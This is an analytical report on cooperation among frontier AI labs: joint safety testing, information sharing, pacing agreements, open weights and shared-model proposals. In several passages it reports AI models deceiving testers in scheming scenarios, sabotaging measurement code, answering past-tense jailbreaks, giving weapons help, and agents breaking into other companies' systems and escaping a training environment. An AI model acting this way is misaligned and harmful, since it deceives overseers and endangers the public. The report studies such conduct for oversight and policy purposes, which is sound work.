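| Anthropic | Subtle sabotage | Claude succeeded more often, mainly because it was the more capable agent |

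The most effective jailbreak against Claude was to put a harmful request in the past tense. When OpenAI asked which tactics for promoting racism had worked best in the past, both Claude models answered, while o3 and o4-mini refused. Claude scored slightly lower overall than the OpenAI models, but OpenAI's researchers read many of the supposed failures and decided that most of the difference came from their automatic grader, which had marked some polite refusals as compliance.

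In one scheming scenario, the model had information that its research funding depended on a success rate staying low, and it had to rewrite the program that measured that rate. The testers watched for deliberate bugs. OpenAI had built nearly all these scenarios to catch its own smaller reasoning models, yet it found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

Anthropic used Claude-based agents to hold thousands of simulated conversations with each lab's models, and ran 50 longer investigations of each model. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, often with little persuasion. Anthropic's researchers were "not acutely concerned" about high-stakes sabotage by any of the models. They were somewhat concerned about misuse and about sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with their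 mistaken beliefs, and every model except o3 raised at least one of these two concerns.

Neither company's account describes a serious fault that surprised the model's developer. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found broadly matched problems it was already working on. It valued Anthropic's less conventional scenarios, such as those about whistleblowing and spiritual conversations, because they covered situations its own tests didn't prioritise. OpenAI's tests gave Anthropic some odd results to investigate. Opus 4 schemed more when it reasoned before acting. When the models had to tutor a student in maths without revealing the answer, Opus 4 with reasoning did much worse than Sonnet 4 without it.

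The exercise is a poor guide to which lab's models were safer, partly because each team knew best how to attack and run its own models. OpenAI's staff developed some attacks in conversations with their own models and then sent the same messages to Claude, which might have had different weak points. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to score the results, and its testing software may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

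OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared. Testing a rival's released models can improve the next version, but it comes too late to prevent a dangerous release.

In the same month, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's commercial access to Claude in a dispute over its terms of use. Both companies said the withdrawal was unrelated to the tests, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. A lab can reasonably let a rival test its models while denying it commercial access.

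### What a tester can find without the weights

A tester who sees a model help plan an attack has found a real fault, whether or not the tester has the model's weights. A test that finds no faults is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n independent conversations all miss the fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who runs 100 conversations has a 37 percent chance of missing a fault that occurs in one conversation in 100, and a 99 percent chance of missing one that occurs in one in 10,000. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the rarer fault at least once, the tester needs about 30,000 conversations, which is as many as a popular model has in a few minutes.

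A model's owner will want to prevent a rival that tests the model from distilling it, which can take as few as 1,000 examples. But a query limit tight enough to prevent distillation would also keep the tester from finding the model's rarer faults. The tester could instead send its questions and grading program to the owner, who would run them and return only the scores and the failures. A neutral organisation could check that the owner had run them honestly.

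Testers also learn more if they can read the model's reasoning. By reading it in the scheming tests, OpenAI's testers found that o3 usually wrote openly that it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 tended to avoid such language even when it went on to deceive. Not every lab gives outsiders this access. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, checked whether models would sabotage safety research, it had the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5, according to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026).

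A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than usual. The institute therefore built realistic scenarios in which the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI lab. When asked directly, models were barely better than chance at telling these scenarios from real use. The results offered initial evidence that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 was not inclined to sabotage, though the institute still treated test awareness as a limit on them.

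The version of a model that a lab sells may also differ from the one it uses itself. According to 龙 in *Anthropico和OpenAI会停止向企业出售他们最先进的AI技术吗？*, Anthropic deliberately weakened its Fable model at cybersecurity tasks before selling access, and labs don't have to weaken the models behind their own applications in the same way. A rival that tests only the public version could badly underestimate what the lab's own version can do.

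Some tests require access to the weights. A tester has to retrain a model and see which safeguards survive to find out what a thief could do with a stolen copy. Researchers who study a model's internal activity need to record it while the model runs. But the owner can let visiting testers do both on its own machines, so they need permission and enough time more than a copy of the model.

A lab can also bring in a nonprofit or a government institute as a reviewer instead of a competitor. The lab can show such a reviewer more, because the reviewer has no competing product to improve. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not negligible risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that led to a catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that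 evaluates AI models.

Independent testers still depend on the labs' consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the UK institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

### Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum

Labs can also tell each other about dangers they have already found. The Frontier Model Forum's six members, which Meserole (2026), its director, lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to do this in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three kinds of information that it covers:

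- flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data
- threats from people trying to steal models or tamper with them
- "capabilities of concern", such as skill at hacking, at helping to make biological weapons, or at acting without human direction

The list doesn't include weights, training code, release dates or plans for future models. A member might learn that a rival's model has become good at hacking, but not how the rival trained it. Sharing is voluntary, so a member can withhold information without breaking any rule.

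In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and safety protocols, and that it had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dangerous requests. Its *Progress Update* gives no count of the warnings and no example of a fault that a member fixed because of one. The agreement has evidently led to some sharing, but outsiders can't tell whether it has prevented much harm.

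Jailbreaks are probably the easiest thing to share, because the same trick often works on several models and a lab gives away little by describing it. Dangerous capabilities are harder to share, because a warning also reveals the lab's progress, as in Ding's model. A confidential forum doesn't help much if the lab's rivals are members.

Labs cooperate more easily against someone outside the group. The commentary *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese developers who distilled their models. All three lose customers to cheap copies, so they had a commercial reason to share as well as a safety one.

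The Frontier Model Forum has acknowledged that goodwill may not be enough to get companies to share. In a May 2026 paper, it called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage them (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). It also plans to try sharing with frontier labs that aren't members, which would be important because labs can't fix flaws they don't know about.

### The testing contract that lapsed

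The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had come close earlier that year to a legally binding agreement that would have formalized their mutual testing. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models through an API for vulnerabilities and dangers, without access to unreleased models. Both promised not to keep the other's data, according to a summary of the report in 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*.

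The promise about data would have ruled out distillation, but it would have been hard to check. The model's owner could have watched for suspicious queries but could not have seen how the tester used the answers.

OpenAI and Anthropic were drafting contracts to test each other's models when they dropped the deal. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, quotes coverage that says they abandoned it "for unknown reasons". One possible reason Ehsan suggests is that each company would have revealed its model's abilities and faults to its strongest competitor. This is only partly convincing, because the deal covered models the companies already sold, and either could have learned a lot as an ordinary customer, though testing with relaxed safeguards would have revealed more.

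Ehsan also suggests using legal liability. If a lab sells a model after a rival has warned it in writing about a danger, anyone the model later harms can use the warning as evidence. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme, said the liability would be "enormous". That might make a lab take warnings more seriously, but it also gives the lab's lawyers a reason to prefer that nobody writes one. A rule requiring every lab to accept outside testing would remove the advantage of not knowing about a danger.

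Even if the companies had signed, the contract would have let them test each other's models but not decide jointly whether to release them. The reported terms did not require a lab to delay or withdraw a model that failed.

### From a staff letter to talks between rivals

Agreements about pace are more demanding, because they limit what a lab may do with its own models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the staff who signed the July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier" did not ask any company to slow down. They asked only for help building the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need. They were especially worried about AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand the results.

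The petition's supporters included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, Axios reported. The petition was therefore partly a statement by the labs' leaders about what they would accept, as well as an appeal from their staff.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12, Amodei argued for restraining the most advanced systems so that researchers could understand the dangers better. He proposed tying each increase in capability to safety requirements, including evaluations, audits and tests of a model's inner workings, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). Altman and Musk quickly endorsed the essay.

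Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He compared the talks to cooperation between airlines and said the three companies didn't need an exemption from antitrust law. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also reported that President Trump strongly opposed limits on AI and had called fears about it "a hoax". The companies therefore could not count on the government to enforce any agreement.

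Amodei went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for a law that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside labs and let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. He announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

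### The planned Standards Authority

Talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have produced a plan for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

The authority would support independent evaluators who work inside each lab and check that the lab follows its safety practices. It would also set rules for reporting safety and security incidents. 龙 reported in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”* that the companies still disagreed in October about whether the authority should test models itself or leave testing to outside organisations.

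The evaluators are the most promising part of the plan. They could examine unreleased models without any file leaving the building, which the lapsed testing deal would not have allowed. They might also notice a lab training a stronger model than it had admitted. Staff who raise concerns informally take a risk, since OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers for what it called improperly sharing information with outside organisations. An evaluator with a recognised right to report would be safer, provided the lab can't choose or dismiss them.

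The dispute over who should test the models concerns both independence and skill. An authority with its own testers could gain experience across several labs and compare their models on equal terms, but the three labs would be paying the people who judge them. Outside organisations are easier to keep independent of the labs, but few can test a frontier model well, and a lab could choose a lenient one unless the authority assigned the testers.

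### OpenAI's proposal for limits on capability

On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Under their plan, the limit can rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a lab must show that it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

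OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which records how well a model predicts text. The measure looks at the probability p that the model gave to each word (or piece of a word) that really came next, and averages over the whole text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. A better model that gives it one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

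The measure suits an agreement between rivals in some ways. Every lab can use the same passage of text, and an auditor needs only the probabilities, not the weights. (The labs would have to adjust for the different ways in which their models divide text into pieces.)

Perplexity tracks danger less well because it mostly reflects pre-training. A lab can make a model much better at hacking or research through post-training and tools without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A limit would also give a lab that wanted to keep building a reason to look weak, the reverse of the usual incentive. The lab could submit an old model and keep the new one secret, so an auditor would have to know about every large training run at the lab.

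OpenAI's post leaves the hardest terms for labs to negotiate. It doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty for breaking the rules.

### Whether an agreement on pace would hold

Labs have slowed down alone, although their leaders have said that no lab can. In August 2026 OpenAI revealed that it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into other companies' systems. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 during a UK government test (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI paused its most capable models again in September when an agent escaped from its training environment, and said the pause had "a real competitive cost".

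These pauses were short, and most followed an accident that had embarrassed the company. They are good evidence that a lab can pause for a few weeks when its own work poses an obvious danger, but much weaker evidence that it would pause for six months over a danger that hasn't yet appeared. In October Altman told staff that OpenAI could not give ground to its competitors, but he described international regulation and a merger of the labs as possible ways out of the competition.

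A standard calculation from game theory shows what a longer agreement would need. Suppose two labs agree to hold back. A lab gains C in each quarter that both comply, T in each quarter that it cheats unnoticed, and R in each quarter once the deal has collapsed into a race. The next quarter counts for a fraction δ of the present one, partly because the race may end before then. If cheating takes k quarters to discover, a lab does at least as well by complying as long as

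δᵏ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

With invented values of T = 5, C = 3, R = 1 and δ = 0.8, the right-hand side is 0.5. The deal holds if the other lab discovers cheating within three quarters, since 0.8³ is 0.51, but fails if discovery takes four. If a third lab stays outside the deal and takes customers from the two that comply, lowering C to 2, the right-hand side rises to 0.75. The deal then holds only if the other lab discovers cheating within one quarter.

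| Situation (illustration) | δ | C | Longest delay in discovery before the deal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs, both in the agreement | 0.8 | 3 | Three quarters |
| A third lab stays outside | 0.8 | 2 | One quarter |
| The race may end very soon | 0.4 | 3 | Fails even at one quarter |

The last row is the most worrying because the threat of future retaliation hardly matters to a lab that believes the race is nearly over. An agreement is therefore weakest when it would be most useful. An outside penalty, such as a fine or a court order, works better then because it doesn't depend on the race continuing. This is a strong argument for Amodei's preference for legislation over a promise between companies.

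The calculation also explains why testing and agreements on pace belong together. Evaluators inside a lab could discover cheating in weeks rather than quarters. Testing a rival's released models would help little, since a lab can break the agreement long before it releases anything. Labs would probably do better to start with limits that evaluators can easily check, such as the start date of a large training run, than with a promise to be careful.

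### The charge that common rules shut out smaller rivals

The companies proposing these rules would gain if new competitors found it harder to enter the market. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, have called this kind of regulation "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms shape the rules to suit themselves. They were objecting to proposals such as Anthropic's draft bill, which would require labs to have two independent safety assessments a year. The bill would also let the US Commerce Department stop the training or use of a model that might cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

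Ehsan makes a similar objection to testing between rivals. Large companies can spread the expense of compliance over more customers, and two leading labs could certify each other in a way that keeps others out without making anyone much safer. There is also some evidence of self-interest. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying together for the government's framework for testing frontier models to also apply to Meta and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company.

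The labs reply that rules binding only cautious developers leave those developers behind. The arithmetic above supports them, since a single outsider can make an agreement much more fragile. Meta and SpaceXAI are also large firms. If a developer spends $300 million on a training run and two assessments cost $2 million each (an invented figure), the assessments add little more than 1 percent to the cost of the run. They would add 40 percent for a company training a $10 million model.

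The critics therefore have a good case against rules that apply to every developer, but a weaker one against rules that apply only to frontier developers. Their concern about who writes the standards is harder to answer. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic alone decide what counts as safe, they could favour methods they already use, and a competitor with a different design would have to meet requirements written for someone else's models. Opening the Standards Authority to any lab above a stated size, and having independent people decide the standards, would remove much of that advantage. It would also make Meta and SpaceXAI more likely to accept the rules. Unless they do, the founders would have little reason to keep following the rules themselves.

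## Open weights and plans for one shared base model

The rules the leading labs are negotiating could make it harder for newcomers to enter the market, while published weights make it easier because a newcomer can start from a finished model. A developer that publishes weights shares them with every rival at once and can't take them back.

### What rivals build on a published model

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under a licence that let anyone modify, sell or distil it. Alongside R1 it released six smaller models, which it made by training versions of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on R1's answers. The next month Perplexity, an American search company, published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided for political reasons.

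Published ideas also spread between labs. DeepSeek had described a design called multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to process long text. Moonshot AI, a competing Chinese lab, combined a variant of it with one of its own designs in Kimi K3, introduced on July 16, 2026, according to the release notes in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日*.

Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27 with a technical report. It also made three pieces of K3's training software freely available: a library that moves data between chips, faster code for its attention design, and a system that runs many AI agents in isolated environments during post-training. Moonshot said it hoped these would help others train their next models. Meta released less with Llama, which came without training code.

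Moonshot kept some commercial rights. According to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), the licence for its earlier K2 model added only one condition, that large commercial users display the model's name. Under K3's licence, a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model. The blog Interconnected points out that almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds that limit. The software company Databricks forbids its customers from using the Kimi models it hosts to build or train a competing model. Such terms can restrain an established company with something to lose in court, but they do little to stop a criminal who has downloaded the weights.

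A lab that trails the leader gives up much less by publishing its weights than the leader would. Customers who want the best model can already buy a closed one, so the trailing lab loses few sales and may gain users, outside improvements and fees from resellers. This is probably why the strongest open models have come from trailing labs.

### The gap after Kimi K3

Before Moonshot's K3 appeared, US officials and AI executives took comfort from estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 then beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's front-end coding tests, though Moonshot acknowledged on its Kimi website that K3 still trailed both models overall. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Moonshot's competitor Anthropic, suspected in *Import AI 465* that Moonshot had tuned K3 to standard tests, somewhat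 weakening its wider abilities.

Government testers found a larger gap in hacking. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, tested K3 jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 also tried to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, but never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The leading models did so in about 20 cases.

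The gap has still been closing. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Clark notes that it was longer for attacks that require chaining many steps together.

These figures measure how good open models have become, but not how much of the improvement came from sharing. Moonshot and DeepSeek have able researchers of their own, and US officials suspect that Chinese labs also distilled American models, which would be sharing without the owners' consent.

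Since July 27, however, publication has directly allowed any company with enough chips to have a model at least as good as K3. This narrows the gap between K3 and weaker models much more than the gap between K3 and the leader, because Moonshot was already just as close to the leader before publication. Publication becomes a problem for the leader later, when several companies rather than one can try to improve on K3.

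### The dispute of July 2026

K3's success started an argument about whether the US government should restrict open weights. The Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese labs that it suspected of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Nvidia and dozens of other companies opposed restrictions in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of July 24. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations, including OpenAI and Google, had signed it.

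The signatories argue that open models let startups and universities use advanced AI without paying a leading lab for every task, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as good as the attackers', and that outsiders can find faults in an open model that might stay hidden in a closed one. They concede that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but want protections tied to demonstrated harms, not a ban. Some signatories also stand to profit. Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune that open models could spread the use of AI and so increase sales of chips from companies like Nvidia.

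Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied that the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* quotes him arguing that developers of open models can't easily apply safeguards, monitor use or withdraw the weights. In a statement for Anthropic, he worried that biology favours attackers, since a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence would take years. He asked for safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

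Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this, because it sells access to closed models. But OpenAI and Google have the same interest, and both signed the letter. OpenAI had been warning policymakers about powerful open models alongside Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. The letter doesn't oblige any signatory to publish its best model.

The two sides disagree mostly about when evidence of danger should count, and neither wants a blanket ban. The developer of a closed model can release it, watch for harm and cut off access if something goes wrong. Nobody can do that with an open model, so by the time harm has been demonstrated, it is too late to withdraw the model. Anthropic has the better argument on this point. The tests would also have to assume that users can bypass the safeguards, as CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

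The signatories have the better argument about models that pass. Some safety research requires a model's weights, and few academics can visit a lab to do it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". If a model fails, its lab can give selected outsiders access without sharing the weights. According to The Next Web, Anthropic does this in Project Glasswing, which lets vetted organisations use its cyber models to find and fix security flaws.

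Tests have little effect if nobody can act on the results. On July 23, CAISI and AISI reported that K3 had finished the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards hadn't stopped the attempts. They took this as a sign that it could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself. Moonshot published the weights four days later.

### Nvidia's coalition

One company trained K3 and everyone else received the result, whereas Nvidia wants several companies to contribute before the weights are published. In March 2026 it launched the Nemotron Coalition with eight AI companies, including Mistral AI, Cursor, Perplexity and Thinking Machines Lab (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia and Mistral, a French developer, were to build a base model together on Nvidia's cloud, which would be the basis for Nvidia's Nemotron 4 family. Members would contribute data, tests and expertise to the base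 model's post-training and further development, and would continue to develop their own models.

In August Nvidia still hadn't finished the final training of Nemotron 4, and the largest version was expected to have at least a trillion parameters, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). On December 1 Nvidia announced that the first version, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027, "built with data, expertise and domain intelligence" from the coalition. That could equally describe joint training or a model that Nvidia trained by itself with some help from others. The second reading would be similar to the earlier Nemotron 3 Ultra, for which Nvidia lists itself as the developer.

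The coalition is therefore still only a plan for joint training. Even if it succeeds, it will be weak evidence about frontier labs. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so it gains when the other members build more AI. Most of those members couldn't afford a frontier training run alone and have no lead to give up. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, would each be strengthening its closest competitor.

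### One organisation for pre-training

Two proposals would share a base model among a limited group and attach conditions. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has outlined the first, which he calls a Pre-Training Project. It would work as follows:

1. One organisation does all frontier pre-training in the West. No other Western developer may increase the "effective compute" it uses for pre-training, meaning the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently its methods use it.
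2. The project tests each base model for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control.
3. It does only the post-training that these two jobs require. This includes making AI agents that help with its research, and checking whether particular post-training methods are safe.
4. Everything else is forbidden to it, and outsiders monitor it closely.
5. More than five companies adapt the base model, build products, sell API access and test the safety of each use.

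Davidson wants to get the main benefit of a merger, an end to the race within the West, without creating a company that controls AI for everyone. The project could not charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying, because it would sell nothing to the public. Customers would still have several suppliers. He accepts that the West might keep racing against other countries, and that more work is needed to establish whether anyone could keep such an organisation within its limits.

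### A joint US and Chinese lab

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) apply a similar idea to the international race, which Davidson's plan leaves out. They think the race is dangerous even before anyone wins, since a country that is falling behind might attack while it still can. They also think disarmament is unrealistic, because a country that gives up advanced AI loses medical and economic benefits along with the weapons, whereas one that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools and hospitals.

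Unlike a missile, a model can be copied, so one country can give it to another and still have its own. The simplest agreement would be for each country to share its best model. Goldstein and Salib reject this because either country could build a better model in secret and hand over an inferior one.

One proposal is for the US and Chinese governments to create the best lab in the world together by merging a leading lab from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into it. The lab would train one base model and make two versions, each adapted to one country's politics and values. The countries would split the computing power for running the models about equally.

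| Arrangement | Shared technology | Shared decisions | Shared stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | A finished model, available to everyone | None | None |
| Nemotron coalition (as planned) | A base model, data and tests | Some, for that model | None announced |
| Pre-Training Project | The best base model | How fast to scale up pre-training, and when a base model is safe to pass on | None between the companies |
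| Joint US and Chinese lab | The base model and the research behind it | How to build the base model | Roughly equal computing power for running it |

### Racing on the same base model

Both designs control pre-training most tightly. A few years ago that would have covered most of the competition, but models now gain much of their skill at coding, mathematics and independent work in post-training, where labs have them attempt huge numbers of tasks and reward them when they succeed. For K3, Moonshot generated tasks on a large scale in general reasoning, general agent work and coding.

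A shared base model could even intensify competition at this stage. The companies would start out evenly matched, which is when safety is lowest in the simplest race models. Whether that matters depends on how much post-training can change a base model that has passed its tests.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 100. The project's base model scores 60, and the project's own best post-training raises this to 80, so the project gives it to the companies. A year later, the companies have found methods that raise the same base model to 105. A dangerous system is now on the market, even though nobody has trained a new base model or broken a rule.

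The project could leave a wider margin, but it would have to guess how inventive its customers will be. A better rule would require companies to resubmit models for testing after any large round of post-training. Regulators could also limit the computing power each company uses for post-training. Without a rule of this kind, the Pre-Training Project would mostly shift the race to post-training instead of ending it. It would probably still slow the race, since even the best post-training starts from what the base model can do.

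The boundary between the stages would also cause disputes. A company could continue pre-training on billions of extra documents and call it adaptation. Inspectors also can't enforce a limit on effective compute just by counting chips. Moonshot estimates that K3's methods get about 2.5 times as much out of each unit of computing as K2's did. A company that switched from K2's methods to K3's would have to cut its computing by 60 percent to keep its effective compute the same, and inspectors would need to understand its research to know how large the cut should be.

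This problem is harder with the two national versions in Goldstein and Salib's plan. Each government could post-train its version for hacking or weapons design, and neither would willingly show the other the results.

### Keeping the central organisation within its limits

The ban on selling products would be fairly easy to enforce. If the Pre-Training Project began to seek customers, the companies it supplied would notice quickly and have good reason to complain.

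Internal use is a much bigger problem. The project needs AI agents for its research, so it would have the most capable AI workforce in the West before anyone else. An inspector who sees 10,000 agents at work can't easily tell whether they are testing a model, designing its successor or planning a campaign to win the project more power. Inspectors would have to read and understand the agents' records, which requires people as skilled as the project's own staff.

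People would also have legitimate reasons to widen the project's role. Each remedy for racing in post-training gives someone more power over the companies, and the project would be the obvious choice to do the extra testing. A government might also ask the project for help in a military emergency. Giving these jobs to a separate regulator would be safer, even though the regulator would know less about the models.

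The project's funding would also affect its decisions. If the project took a share of the companies' revenue, it would gain from releasing models early. A fixed fee would avoid this, but the companies could threaten to withhold it. Public funding would give a government influence over what the project builds. OpenAI's restructuring suggests that a founding document alone is weak protection when large sums are involved.

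### Extra copies and theft

Suppose each organisation that holds the weights has a 2 percent chance per year of losing them to a thief, independently of the others. With n holders, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

| Holders of the weights (illustration) | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| The project alone | 2% |
| The project and six companies | 13% |
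| The same seven, but one company has a 10 percent risk | 20% |

Holders that use the same security software share some of its flaws, so real risks wouldn't be fully independent and the total might be lower. But a determined thief would look for the weakest holder, which pushes the total up. Size offers limited protection. K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison, and a thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy that in about three and a half hours. (A lab can lengthen this greatly by restricting how much data may leave the building.)

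Under the Pre-Training Project, every company would have the best base model, so a thief could steal it from any of them. Separate labs also give thieves several targets, but each lab holds a different model, and only one holds the best.

The project could keep the weights in its own data centres and let companies adapt the model remotely, by sending in training data and receiving access to their own versions. Only the project would then hold the weights, which would make them more secure than if each company had a copy. But the companies would be less independent, because the project could see their data and cut off any company it disliked. A neutral data-centre operator that holds the weights but has no say over training or customers might be a reasonable compromise.

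### Equal weights, unequal computing power

Goldstein and Salib's last condition is that computing power be split equally. They point out that the world's best model is of little use to a country without the chips to run it, and not much more use to a country that can run only one copy for every 10,000 its rival runs.

An Nvidia H200, a chip common in AI data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 12 of them just to hold K3's weights. A country with 1.2 million such chips could hold 100,000 copies of the model, while one with 120 could hold 10. Both would have the same model, but the first could have far more AI scientists, programmers or hackers working at once. It could also use them to improve the model, so the two countries' models wouldn't stay equal for long unless each improvement went back into the shared one.

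The same thing would happen among the companies in Davidson's plan. If one owned ten times as many chips as the others, it could serve more customers and do more post-training with the same base model. Equal access to the weights would then mostly favour the companies that already own large data centres, unless the project or a government rationed computing power as well.

Rationing chips is much harder than sharing weights, because chips are scarce. In an essay on cooperation between states, axrlab (2026) argues that each country fears helping a rival that won't share in return, and thinks international physics laboratories such as CERN succeeded partly because no country could put their discoveries to immediate use.

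An equal split would also contradict American policy, which restricts China's access to advanced chips. Amodei, who favours cooperation between American labs, wants to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments. He therefore wants unequal computing power, which Goldstein and Salib think would defeat the purpose of sharing the model.

Even willing governments would need a way to check the split. Many of the chips that run a model can also train one, so a country could report a data centre as serving hospitals and use it for a secret military project. If each country held a copy of the joint base model, that project could start from a frontier model instead of from scratch. Goldstein and Salib rely on the joint lab staying ahead of any such project because it would have the best researchers and the most computing power. That is plausible if the project starts from scratch, but much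 less so if it starts with the lab's own weights. Inspectors would have to count the chips in both countries and monitor how they were used, from the day the lab opened.

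## Proposals to put the leading labs into one organisation

If labs shared a base model, several companies would still adapt it and sell the results. Some proposals go further and put all frontier development into one organisation, such as the merger that Altman described to OpenAI's staff in October 2026.

### Altman's three options

The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported the talk, citing two people who knew about it, according to 龙. Altman's first option is an international inspectorate like the IAEA, which would enforce safety standards while the labs stayed separate. Every country that develops frontier models would have to take part.

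He called the second option the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Under this plan, the main labs could either merge or stay separate and route their work through one international body, which would supply new models to the participating countries.

The third is the "Eliezer plan", named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, one developer builds AI that can improve itself, becomes rich enough to deprive every rival of computing power, and "melts everyone else's GPUs" (the chips that train and run AI models). Altman called this "terrible" and said he had included it only for completeness. Some employees took the label as a dig at Anthropic, because Yudkowsky has ties to some of its core members.

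| Option | Shared technology | Shared decisions | Shared stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | None needed | Safety limits | None |
| Demis plan, labs merge | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Demis plan, labs route work through one body | Whatever they hand over | At least who receives the models | Depends on how the body pays them |
| One firm shuts out the rest | None | None, since one firm decides alone | None |

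Altman leaned towards the inspectorate and said OpenAI would have to choose within a year which path to push. Six weeks later he and Brockman proposed the shared limits on capability. Separate labs could adopt these, so OpenAI seems to be moving in that direction. Constantin quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future.

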